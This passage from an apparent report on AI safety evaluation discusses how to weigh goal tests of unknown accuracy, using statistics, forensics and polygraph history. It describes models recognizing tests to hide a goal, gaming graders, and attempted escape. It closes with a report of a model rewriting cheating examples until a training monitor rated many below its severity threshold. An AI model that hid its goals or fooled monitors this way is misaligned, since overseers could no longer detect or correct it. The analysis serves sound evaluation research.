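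The frequencies of the $2^J$ possible combinations add up to 1, so $2^J-1$ of them are free to vary. The unknowns are *g* and two rates for each test, plus any correlations between the tests' errors.

| Tests | Free frequencies | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if every pair's errors may be correlated in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
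| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

Three tests with independent errors provide just enough information. Suppose, for illustration, that three equally accurate tests each flag 240 of 1,000 models. Any two of them both flag 136, and all three flag 103. Unrelated tests would both flag only about 58, so something must be causing them to agree. If *j* and *k* are two of the tests, their excess agreement (136 − 58, or about 0.078 as a share of all models) equals

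$$g(1-g)(s_j-f_j)(s_k-f_k)$$

A prevalence of 20%, with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, would produce this excess, but so would a prevalence of 30% with less accurate tests. The number of models flagged by all three tests distinguishes the two explanations, because it would be 103 under the first and 89 under the second.

A mirror-image solution fits equally well, with a prevalence of 80%, a sensitivity of 10% and a false-positive rate of 80%. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) removes such solutions by discarding any in which the sensitivity is lower than the false-positive rate. That is reasonable for most medical tests. For a goal test, it rules out by assumption the possibility that models with the goal recognize the test and behave unusually well.

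### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers use them in two populations with different prevalences. Each population contributes three free frequencies, for a total of six, which matches the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two false-positive rates and two prevalences. If the prevalences were equal, the second population would only repeat the information from the first.

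*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Richard Evans, 2022) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers. The method requires each test to be equally accurate in both populations, and Evans advises choosing two classifiers that work on different principles, so that they don't make mistakes for the same reasons. Yet in his own example, he trains two classifiers with different algorithms on the same data, so a flaw in the data could cause errors in both.

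An evaluator could try the method on two sets of models, one trained in a way that seems likely to produce the goal and one trained differently. But the training method can also change how well a test works, as Szablewski and colleagues found with their 61 organisms. The training difference that makes the goal more common in one set may therefore also make the tests more accurate in one set than in the other.

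### Two tests that make the same mistake

Suppose that none of 100 models has the goal, but 20 of them role-play readily, and two staged temptations both flag those 20 and clear the other 80. An analysis that assumes independent errors normally has too many unknowns to estimate accuracy from two tests in one population, but it can do so when the tests agree perfectly. Under that assumption, perfect agreement is possible only if each test gives the same result for every model with the goal, and the same result for every model without it. The estimates are therefore that 20% of the models have the goal and both tests are perfect, once the mirror-image solution is excluded (the 80 cleared models have the goal and both tests are always wrong). The true prevalence is zero, and both tests have a false-positive rate of 20%.

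The analysis has correctly found two groups of models, but it doesn't identify what distinguishes them. The evaluator supplied the label "has the goal".

Adding a better test doesn't help. Suppose an activation reading is unaffected by role-play and wrongly flags 5% of the models, one of the 20 and four of the 80. The analysis would give this third test a detection rate of one in 20, the same as its false-positive rate, which would make the test look worthless.

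The mistake matters when the evaluator applies the results to a new target. Suppose that both temptations would flag 60% of models that have the goal. Two positive results would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise a 2% starting probability to 5.8%. An evaluator who believed the analysis would instead be certain that the target had the goal.

### What simulations show about correlated errors

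Statisticians can measure this kind of damage by simulating patients whose true state they know. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) simulated five tests for a disease that 20% of patients had. In one version, the tests had sensitivities of 55% to 70%, and the correlations between their errors ranged from weak to strong. The table gives the sum of the typical errors in estimating sensitivity and specificity (1 − *f*), in percentage points.

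| Assumption about the tests' errors | 300 patients | 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Correlated in a restricted pattern | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 |
| Correlated in any pattern, with well-chosen priors | 8.8 | 4.2 |

With 3,000 patients, the independence model's 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 29% of the time. The restricted model, which medical researchers often use, derives all ten correlations in a group from five numbers. It couldn't represent the true pattern of correlations, and its estimates got worse with more data. These problems were smaller when the tests were highly sensitive, since such tests detect most patients with the disease whether or not their errors are related.

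Under the most successful priors, the first test was a reference whose errors might be unrelated to the others', while the errors of the remaining four were positively correlated. The analysis was also based on a good prior estimate of the reference test's accuracy, including a false-positive rate near 1%. An evaluator with only unvalidated goal tests has no such reference. Priors can also make estimates less accurate. When the tests were independent, forcing every correlation to be positive raised the error with 300 patients from 8.8 points to between 12 and 14.

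Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated tests for HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, along with a more complex hypothetical case. In the leishmaniasis and tuberculosis simulations, increasing the number of patients from 2,000 to 5,000 barely changed the bias from assuming independence, but it substantially reduced the bias of most models that included the right correlations. They also tried shrinkage priors, which allow any pair of tests to be correlated but pull unnecessary correlations toward zero. These worked almost as well as knowing the right pairs when errors were correlated only among diseased patients. When errors were correlated in both groups, the computation converged in only 78% of attempts, and the estimates were more biased than those from a model given the right pairs but less biased than those from a model that assumed independence.

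Goal tests probably resemble the harder case, in which tests share errors. Role-play can cause several tests to raise false alarms on a model without the goal, and evaluation awareness can cause several tests to miss the goal in a model that has it. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that adding terms for dependence between tests can leave too little information for a unique answer.

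*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) examined, across 504 simulated settings, two common checks that use poor model fit to identify which tests share errors. The later simulation study reports that these checks are unreliable for this purpose. In the HIV simulations, the independence model fitted badly but still estimated accuracy without bias. A good fit does not guarantee correct estimates either. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) cites a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different patterns of dependence can fit the same data equally well and imply different accuracies.

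### Few models and rare goals

These simulations used hundreds or thousands of patients. An evaluator has few distinct models, and models from one developer may closely resemble each other. As with AuditBench, repeated runs on the same models can't compensate for having too few models.

Shared errors are more damaging when the goal is rare. Suppose 2% of models have the goal and two tests each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Among 1,000 models, correct detection would cause about 10 more models to test positive on both tests than expected by chance. If half of each test's false positives came from the same models, which readily role-play, those false positives would add about 42 more. Shared errors would then account for more than four fifths of the excess agreement.

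Shared misses are harder to notice. Suppose half the models with the goal recognize every test and act exactly like clean models, which each test flags 10% of the time. Each test catches 80% of the other models with the goal. Latent class analysis would group the hidden half with the clean models and estimate a sensitivity of 80%, when the true figure is 45%. The estimated likelihood ratio for a negative result would be 0.22 instead of 0.61, so a pass would seem much more reassuring than it is. No check of fit could reveal the error, because the incorrect statistical model would fit the data perfectly.

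### Judges from one model family

Different tests can also share errors because the same model interprets their results. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 relied on its predecessor, Opus 4.7, at several stages. Opus 4.7 summarized training transcripts to help screen for worrying behavior, and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training was also one of two investigators in about 2,600 automated audit sessions, alongside Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

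These procedures could agree that Opus 4.8 is safe because it is, or because related models overlook the same signs. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and checked whether the judge favored work labeled as Claude's. That check would not detect an error that Opus 4.7 makes regardless of the label. Two outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, also ran evaluations, which provide some independence but covered fewer scenarios.

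A second judge reading a model's written reasoning can't find anything the model left out of it, but a different kind of test might. In about 0.1% of the training episodes in the assessment, Opus 4.8's written reasoning included speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. A tool that translates activations into text found signs that the model was exploiting its awareness of a grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the 0.5% includes cases Anthropic considered benign.

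### Agreement with a validated test

Agreement between two tests is more informative when one has known error rates and the other is unlikely to make the same mistakes. The evaluator still has to allow for the validated test's errors. Subtil and colleagues show that if researchers treat an imperfect reference as perfect, independent errors make a new test look less accurate than it is, while positively correlated errors raise its apparent accuracy.

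The first effect can be very large when the goal is rare. Suppose 2% of models have the goal, the validated test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the new test has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Most of the validated test's positives would be false, so the new test would agree with only 22% of them. An evaluator who treated those positives as correct would estimate the new test's sensitivity at 22% instead of 60%. The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

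Agreement with a validated test can raise a new test's weight. The earlier illustrative test has a 50% chance of working (*s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) and a 50% chance of being uninformative, in which case it returns a positive result 30% of the time whether or not the model has the goal. A positive result from it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.75. Suppose a validated test has already been run on six other models, and three now have a 90% probability of having the goal while the other three have a 5% probability. The new test flags the first three and clears the rest. A working test would produce these six results 25% of the time, and an uninformative one 0.9% of the time. The probability that the new test works therefore rises to 96%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result on the target model rises to 7.3.

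This calculation assumes that the two tests don't share errors. Suppose the evaluator sees a 10% chance that the new test responds to whatever the validated test responds to, and lowers the chance that it is uninformative to 40%. A test that copies the validated one would agree with it on all six models, so the six agreements raise the probability of copying from 10% to 44%. If the validated test has already flagged the target, the agreements make the new test less useful as a second opinion, because they lower the ratio for a positive result from 2.3 to 1.8.

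The evaluator therefore needs a reason, apart from the agreement, to think that the tests' errors have different causes. A staged temptation is better paired with an activation reading that doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation of the transcript than with a second temptation scored by the same judge. Role-play might still trigger both tests, so the evaluator should also compare their results on clean models that role-play readily.

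### The variety-of-evidence thesis

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Independent sources are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is hard to explain unless the hypothesis is true.

Using their model of partly reliable sources, Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions in which repeating one test can be stronger evidence than using different tests. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of working, with the same rates as before, but a broken test now gives a positive at random only 10% of the time. One positive has a ratio of 4.5. Two positives from different tests with independent faults have a ratio of about 20, while two positives from the same test on two new scenarios have a ratio of 32.5. A broken test would rarely give two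 positives in a row, so the second positive is also evidence that the test works, which here outweighs the advantage of variety.

The exception depends on how tests fail. If a broken test instead always gives the same answer, with a 10% chance that this answer is "positive", two positives from the same test give a ratio of only 6.7, while positives from two different tests still give 20. Claveau showed that if unreliable sources are biased in this way, the thesis holds again when comparing fully independent sources with fully dependent ones. The thesis can still fail for partly dependent sources, where a little more independence sometimes weakens the support.

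A different kind of test that barely separates models with the goal from models without it may add less than another run of a good test. But graders' faults tend to persist from one test to the next, so an evaluator who can run only one more test should usually change the judge or the mechanism rather than write another scenario that tempts the model.

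## Discounting, excluding or using a test only to flag cases

An evaluator who has estimated a goal test's accuracy still needs a policy for using its results. Discounting means giving a result less weight than it would deserve if the evaluator knew the test worked. Exclusion means giving it no weight until someone has validated the test. Flag-only use means investigating further after a positive result and giving a negative result no weight.

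### Discounting

Discounting gives a result as much weight as the evidence about the test supports, so the weight changes a little each time researchers try the test on another model organism. Exclusion gives the result no weight until the validation study reaches the required size, and full weight from then on.

The expected-accuracy rule, E[*s*]/E[*f*], already discounts a test's results. In the two-state example, a 50% chance that the test is uninformative lowers the ratio for a positive result from 8 to 2.75 and raises the ratio for a negative result from 0.22 to 0.56. But the evaluator has to specify how a faulty test would behave to use the rule. Two shortcuts require only the ratios the test would have if it worked and the chance that it doesn't.

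Glenn Shafer described one way to discount a test in his 1976 theory of evidence. The evaluator divides one unit of belief between "has the goal", "lacks the goal" and "unknown". If the test were certain to work, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 8 would put 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, on "has the goal" and the other 0.125 on "unknown". To allow for a 50% chance that the test is uninformative, the evaluator moves half of the 0.875 to "unknown", which then holds 0.5625. The whole unit is compatible with the model having the goal, but only the 0.5625 is compatible with the model lacking it. The evaluator therefore multiplies the prior odds that the model has the goal by 1/0.5625, or 1.78.

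Power discounting raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which is the same as multiplying the weight by that number. With a power of 0.5, the ratios of 8 and 0.22 become 2.8 and 0.47. Statisticians who borrow data from earlier clinical trials use a similar method, called the power prior.

The table applies all three methods to illustrative tests from earlier in the report. Each cell gives the ratio for a positive result, then the ratio for a negative one.

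| Test | Expected accuracy | Shafer | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of being uninformative, and then positive 30% of the time | 2.75, 0.56 | 1.78, 0.61 | 2.83, 0.47 |
| The same, but positive 90% of the time | 1.70, 0.30 | 1.78, 0.61 | 2.83, 0.47 |
| *s* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, with a 10% chance of a fault that makes it positive 90% of the time | 9.9, 0.11 | 9.9, 0.19 | 456, 0.13 |

Power discounting comes very close to the right answer for a positive result in the top row, but only by luck. Neither shortcut distinguishes the top row from the middle one, because neither accounts for how the test fails. Shafer's method in effect assumes that a faulty test gives positives as often as a working test does on models with the goal (80%), and negatives as often as a working test does on models without it (90%). No test can do both, because the two rates add up to more than 100%, so at least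 one of the two ratios is always too weak.

The error in the bottom row is more serious. A 10% chance of that fault should limit the ratio for a positive result to about 10, but power discounting doesn't impose that limit. It would raise a 2% starting probability to 90%, when the correct figure is 17%.

Shafer's separate entry for "unknown" is useful in a written assessment because it shows readers how much of the belief has no evidence behind it. But it can mislead an evaluator who leaves out the prior odds. After one positive result in the top row, "has the goal" would get 0.44 of the belief, which looks like at least a 44% chance, even if only 2% of models have the goal. An evaluator who can say anything about how the test might fail should use the expected-accuracy rule instead of either shortcut.

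Discounting each test separately does not correct for errors that the tests share. Suppose a target tests positive on twelve doubtful tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios would raise a 2% probability to 73%. If all twelve tests depend on one grader and always agree, the right figure is 3%. An evaluator who excluded all twelve would at least avoid this mistake.

### Exclusion in criminal courts

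The best-known argument for exclusion concerns forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, bitemarks or the marks a gun leaves on a bullet. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, made it in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). PCAST held that without estimates of a method's accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples match "has no probative value" and could seriously prejudice a jury. It also held that experience, professional judgment and agreement among practitioners could not replace measured error rates.

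PCAST allowed researchers to measure the accuracy of each step separately when a method's steps are fully specified, as in DNA analysis of a sample from one person. For methods that rely on human judgment, it required them to treat the examiner as a black box, by having many examiners decide many cases and counting how often they are wrong. Most goal tests would have to meet this stricter requirement, since a person or another model has to interpret what the target did. An evaluator who measured the grader's error rate but only estimated how often the target recognizes the scenario would not meet it.

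PCAST had good reason to distrust experts' confidence. Some forensic examiners had told courts that their error rate was zero. When the FBI rechecked some of its microscopic hair comparisons with DNA tests in 2002, 11% of the hairs that examiners had matched came from different people. Initial results from a later review of testimony in more than 3,000 cases showed that FBI examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in over 95% of the trials where their testimony counted against the defendant.

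The hair comparisons also show why "no probative value" is too strong as a claim about what to believe. DNA testing did not contradict the other 89% of the matches. That may partly be because the police often had the right person already, but it is hard to believe that the comparisons carried no information until the FBI measured their accuracy. An evaluator who gives a test a weight of exactly zero is assuming that E[*s*] equals E[*f*], and that assumption needs a reason too. The claim is easier to defend as a rule about what experts may tell a jury. An examiner without error rates has no basis for telling jurors how strong the evidence from a match is, and they are likely to assume that it is very strong.

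Excluding a test can also push researchers to validate it. Courts at first treated DNA evidence as infallible, although laboratories had no validated procedure for declaring a match. After a New York court refused to admit it in a 1989 case, scientists worked together on reliable methods, and DNA analysis became the standard by which people judge other forensic techniques. When practitioners feared that excluding bitemarks would make some defendants harder to convict, PCAST similarly replied that the remedy was to develop valid methods rather than admit invalid ones, but it doubted that anyone could make bitemark analysis valid. Exclusion encourages validation only where validation is possible, and AI goal tests are hard to validate because developers can't easily produce a frontier model known to have a hidden goal.

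The Department of Justice rejected the recommendations on admissibility within days, as The Intercept reported in *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). In January 2021, after several courts had relied on PCAST to limit testimony about firearms, the department published a *Statement on the PCAST Report* in which it called some of PCAST's claims "fundamentally erroneous". It summarized its objections in a press release, *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors*. The department argued that examiners' work isn't a science of measurement, because they compare features by eye and state their conclusions in words. It also denied that there is only one accepted way to validate a method, or that any single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners and cases.

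The argument about measurement is weak because researchers can count how often a conclusion stated in words is wrong. The argument about error rates is better. Szablewski and colleagues found that a goal test's accuracy can change greatly with how researchers train the model organisms, so an error rate from one study may not apply to the next model. That is a reason to measure accuracy under more conditions and allow for the variation, but it doesn't support testimony from people who have measured nothing.

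Excluding doubtful evidence is cautious in a criminal court but can be risky for an AI developer. When a court excludes a doubtful forensic match, acquittal becomes more likely, and criminal law treats a wrongful acquittal as a lesser error than a wrongful conviction. If a developer will release a model unless there is evidence against it, excluding a doubtful alarm makes release more likely. The cautious course for that developer would be to exclude passes from unvalidated tests but keep the alarms.

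### Polygraph screening

The US government has long used polygraphs to look for spies among its employees. This screening is closer to goal testing than a criminal trial is, because the examiner asks about a hidden disposition that almost nobody has, and anyone who does has a motive to beat the test. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

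The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, at least among people with no training in countermeasures. But it refused to apply those results to screening, in which examiners ask vaguer questions and often can't establish the true answer. It judged that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower, and worried that spies would have the incentive and resources to learn countermeasures.

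The committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an optimistic accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and compared two thresholds. The likelihood ratios are calculated from its counts.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Ratio for a fail | Ratio for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5.0 | 0.24 |
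| Lenient | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 0.80 |

A failed test raises the probability that someone is a spy from 0.1% to only 0.5% with the suspicious threshold and to 4.9% with the lenient one, but eight of the ten spies pass with the lenient threshold. The National Research Council called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening.

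The committee recommended that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat positives "only as triggers for detailed follow-up investigation" and never as grounds for action against an employee. It reached this position, which is close to flag-only use, by considering error rates and consequences together, whereas PCAST asked whether a method was valid enough to present in court.

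### Good's proof that free evidence never hurts

A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 is an argument against any policy of exclusion. He proved that an ideal reasoner's expected utility is never lower if they look at free evidence before acting than if they act without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces related arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954.

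Let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $E_k$ the possible results, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of action $j$ if $H_i$ is true. An agent who acts without looking at the result must choose one action for all cases, so the best available expected utility is

$$\max_j\sum_k\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

An agent who looks first can choose a separate action for each result, and expects

$$\sum_k\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

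The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the informed agent could take the same action whatever the result. It is strictly larger unless a single action is best for every result.

Suppose that releasing a model with the goal causes a loss of 100 units and delaying any release causes a loss of 3. If the model has a 2% probability of having the goal, release has an expected loss of 2, so the developer releases. Now suppose the developer can first run the test from the two-state example, and that running it adds no loss. A positive result, which has a 20.7% chance, raises the probability to 5.3%. The expected loss from release is then 5.3, so the developer delays and loses 3. A negative result lowers the probability to 1.1%, and the developer releases with an expected loss of 1.1. Running the test reduces the overall expected loss from 2 to 1.5, even though the test has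 an even chance of being worthless. If a delay caused a loss of 6 instead, the developer would release after either result, so the test would have no value but would do no harm.

The proof concerns evidence that someone can choose to collect. Good extended it to evidence already in hand by treating that evidence as a record, and the act of consulting it as a free observation. An evaluator who already has the transcript of a staged escape is therefore in the same position as one deciding whether to run the test. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain observations, such as a transcript that probably shows an attempted escape.

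Good's conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Schwarz examines in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The agent must expect to update correctly and then choose the best action, and the information must not change what the actions are worth. Reading a summary of a crime novel before deciding whether to read the book, for example, makes the book less worth reading. A goal test can fail this last condition if developers respond to a positive result by training the model until it passes. The training may teach the model only to pass, which would make later tests less informative.

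The theorem can also fail for people who use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a test is either right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, and the evaluator won't say how likely each possibility is. The evaluator puts the probability of the goal at 2% before the test. Either result widens this to a range of 0.2% to 15.5%. A developer who delays whenever the upper end exceeds 5% will therefore delay whatever the result, and would have done better not to run the test. An evaluator who treated the two possibilities as equally likely would stay at 2%.

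### Why an institution might still exclude results

"Expected utility" in Good's proof means the utility that the agent expects given its own beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, free evidence can make decisions worse. With the same illustrative costs, a developer who starts from a 5% probability would delay. Suppose the developer is sure that the test works, with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, but it is actually uninformative and gives a negative 70% of the time. A negative result lowers the developer's estimate to 1.2% and leads to a release, so the true expected cost rises from 3 to 4.4.

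Institutions also don't see all the evidence. A developer may run several tests and publish only the most reassuring results. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each with *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.20, and publishes a negative result whenever it gets at least one. It would get one 95% of the time for a model with the goal, and almost always for a model without it. The published negative therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, but a reader who didn't know about the other four tests would use 0.56. The correct calculation requires knowing how many tests the developer ran, and outsiders may have no way to find out.

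The same result can also be counted twice. A manager who has heard about a positive result may already have moved from 2% to 5.3% by the time someone asks for a prior probability. Multiplying the odds by 2.75 again gives 13%. This is most likely to happen in a large organization, where the people who set the prior, run the tests and write the assessment may all have discussed the same transcript.

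The evaluator may also be under pressure to reassure. Discounting relies on judgment, so a biased evaluator can shift the result through choices that each look defensible. Suppose two tests seem equally doubtful, and one comes out positive and the other negative. An honest evaluator who gives each a 50% chance of working would get a combined ratio of 1.5 and raise a 2% probability to 3.1%. Someone who wants to release the model could give the positive test a 20% chance of working and the negative one an 80% chance. The combined ratio would then be 0.54, and the probability would fall to 1.1%. A rule that excluded both results would leave the probability at 2%, which is closer to the honest estimate of 3.1% than the biased estimate is.

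Most of these problems can be remedied without excluding the test. The evaluator can write down E[*s*] and E[*f*] before running the test, the developer can register its list of tests in advance, and someone who hasn't seen the results can set the prior. These steps restore much of what Good's theorem requires. When a developer has taken none of them, an outsider has a sound reason to give no weight to passes on its unvalidated tests. The outsider has much less reason to ignore alarms from those tests, because a developer has little motive to exaggerate them.

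### Using a test only to flag cases

Using a test only to flag cases treats alarms and passes differently. This is appealing because an evaluator can act on a suspicious result without claiming that the model has the goal, and nobody can declare a model safe because it passed a doubtful test.

Suppose evaluators ran the two-state test on 1,000 models, of which 20 have the goal. With *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.20, it would flag 11 of the 20 and 196 of the other 980. A flagged model then has a 5.3% chance of having the goal, up from 2%. If follow-up investigations are always correct, the developer has to pay for 207 of them to catch 11 models. Following up flags is therefore justified only if catching a model is worth about 19 times the cost of an investigation, or about 38 times if investigations find only half the real cases.

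The 793 unflagged models include nine with the goal, so the developer should investigate them too if catching a case is worth more than about 88 times the cost of an investigation. The flag therefore changes the decision only if a catch is worth between 19 and 88 times that cost. If the goal could lead to a catastrophe and an audit takes a few weeks, a catch could easily be worth more than 88 times the cost. The test is then useful only if the developer has too few auditors to examine every model, because it can help them decide which to examine first.

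These figures depend heavily on how common the goal is. The National Research Council found that the ratio of false alarms to correct detections depends much more on the share of deceptive people among those tested than on the test's accuracy or threshold. In its example, a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.80 is set to catch half of all liars. Among criminal suspects with a 50% chance of guilt, 81% of those who fail would be lying, compared with 0.4% in a group where one person in 1,000 is deceptive. An evaluator who can't say whether the goal occurs in one model in ten or one in 1,000 therefore can't say whether flags are worth pursuing.

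Flags are also of little use without a follow-up that can settle them. Doctors can screen with imperfect tests largely because they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years. For goal tests, having the same grader read the same transcript again would settle little. A full audit, or a version of the scenario in which the suspicious act would not serve the goal, is more likely to settle the flag. If a hypothetical follow-up had a likelihood ratio of 10 for a positive result and 0.2 for a negative one, the probability for a flagged model would go from 5.3% to 36% after a positive or 1.1% after a negative.

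Each added test also raises the chance of a false flag. A model with none of the goals being tested for has an 89% chance of receiving at least one flag if it takes ten independent tests, each with a 20% false-positive rate. If each test's rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps adding unvalidated tests to a flag-only program will eventually flag almost every model, and its staff will learn to ignore the flags.

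### Whether a negative can count for nothing

Flag-only use appears to break the rules of probability. If a positive result raises the probability of the goal, a negative one has to lower it, because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the two probabilities that might follow:

$$P(G)=P(+)\,P(G\mid +)+P(-)\,P(G\mid -)$$

In the example, the test has a 20.7% chance of a positive result, which raises the estimate to 5.3%, and a 79.3% chance of a negative one, which lowers it to 1.1%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average to the starting 2%. If a positive result raises the estimate, a negative one must therefore lower it. An evaluator who moved up to 5.3% after a positive but stayed at 2% after a negative would expect, before running the test, to end up more suspicious than at the start.

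This error grows with the number of tests. If a model lacks the goal, the evaluator multiplies the odds that it has the goal by 2.75 after a fifth of the tests and by 1 after the rest. The average multiplier is therefore 1.35, when Turing's check requires 1. Ten independent tests would multiply these odds by 20 on average.

The objection is much weaker when a test is rarely positive for any model. Suppose the evaluators count only unmistakable evidence, such as a written plan to escape followed by an attempt. The sensitivity might be 0.1 and the false-positive rate 0.001, again for illustration. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability from 2% to 67%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.90 and lowers it from 2% to 1.8%. Ignoring the negative result is slightly wrong, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points will seldom affect a decision. The lenient polygraph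 threshold is similar, with ratios of 51 for a positive and 0.80 for a negative. The National Research Council observed that a pass under such a threshold adds little to the knowledge that very few employees are spies.

Rounding doesn't justify disregarding negative results from the two-state test when forming an opinion, because they carry real information. A ratio of 0.56 nearly halves the odds, and five negatives from tests with independent faults would lower a 2% probability to 0.1%.

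The better defense of flag-only use is that it can limit what evaluators do without limiting what they believe. An evaluator can think that a negative result has lowered the probability to 1.1% and, without contradiction, follow a rule that a pass on an unvalidated test may not justify a release or fewer precautions elsewhere. PCAST drew a similar line when it accepted exploratory methods in criminal investigations but not as proof at trial.

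A rule for action should be judged by its consequences, including its effect on the people who work under it. If negative results can't help justify a release, a developer gains nothing by running tests that are easy to pass or by hiding the ones its model failed. The drawback is that the rule sometimes forbids an action the evidence supports. For example, if a developer would waive an expensive audit when the probability is below 1.5%, a negative that lowers it to 1.1% should be enough to waive the audit, but the rule prevents this. If the threshold is 0.5%, that negative would not be enough anyway, so the rule makes no difference. Evaluators should record negatives in any case, because they can be weighted properly if someone later validates the test.

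People may follow the half of the rule that limits action on positive results and forget the half about negative ones. A commission led by the former FBI director William Webster recommended in 2002 that the FBI not punish employees solely because of polygraph results, but did not explicitly address the danger of trusting a pass. The National Research Council's committee spoke to officials at several agencies, including the FBI, and found a widespread belief that passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. The committee thought Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, could have taken the FBI's test three times in 15 years and probably passed each time.

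### Matching the policy to the test

The table gives illustrative recommendations for a goal that 2% of models have, assuming that follow-up investigations always correctly determine whether a model has the goal. The third column gives the value of catching a case as a multiple of the cost of one investigation. If a developer chooses which results to publish, outsiders should exclude its passes on unvalidated tests, whichever row applies.

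| Expected *s* | Expected *f* | Value of a catch ÷ cost of follow-up | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 to 234 | Discounting: count both results, and follow up positives |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Below 19 | Discounting: count both results, but don't follow up a positive without other evidence |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 19 to 88 | Discounting for belief and flag-only use for action |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Above 88 | Investigate every model, and use the test only to decide which to examine first |
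| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.5 to 55 | Flag-only use for both belief and action |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Below 45 | Discounting: a negative halves the odds, but a positive adds almost nothing and shouldn't raise a flag |
| No reason to expect *s* to exceed *f*, or the reverse | | Any | Exclusion until someone tries the test on models with known goals |

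## How AI developers' safety reports weigh unvalidated tests

Developers must decide whether to release a model even when they don't know how accurate their goal tests are, and some publish their reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's staff used heavily and a small group of customers could try. Anthropic asked whether the model would attempt something that could lead to serious harm, such as undermining safety research or copying its own weights to an outside server, and whether the attempt would succeed. Goal tests mainly help answer the first question. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

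### The evidence about Mythos Preview

Anthropic first argued that if an earlier model had been pursuing a hidden goal, warning signs would have appeared after release. None had, so it concluded that its training process probably doesn't tend to produce such goals. But Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs, so Anthropic gave this argument "less overall weight" than before. It also cited experiments in which small changes to its usual training did not readily produce subtly misaligned models. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a much less capable model, which Anthropic said "significantly limits our confidence" that the finding applies to Mythos Preview.

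Two checks on training also shaped this starting belief, although neither is a goal test. Before training, Anthropic screened the tasks for flaws that might reward cheating. It fixed many but missed some, and it has not measured how well the screening works. During training, a monitor checked for misbehavior. In Anthropic's tests, it caught about 90% of a set of known cheating methods. The company then let Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. Given up to 50 attempts and shown the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got the monitor to rate about 40% of the methods below the threshold for a severe issue.

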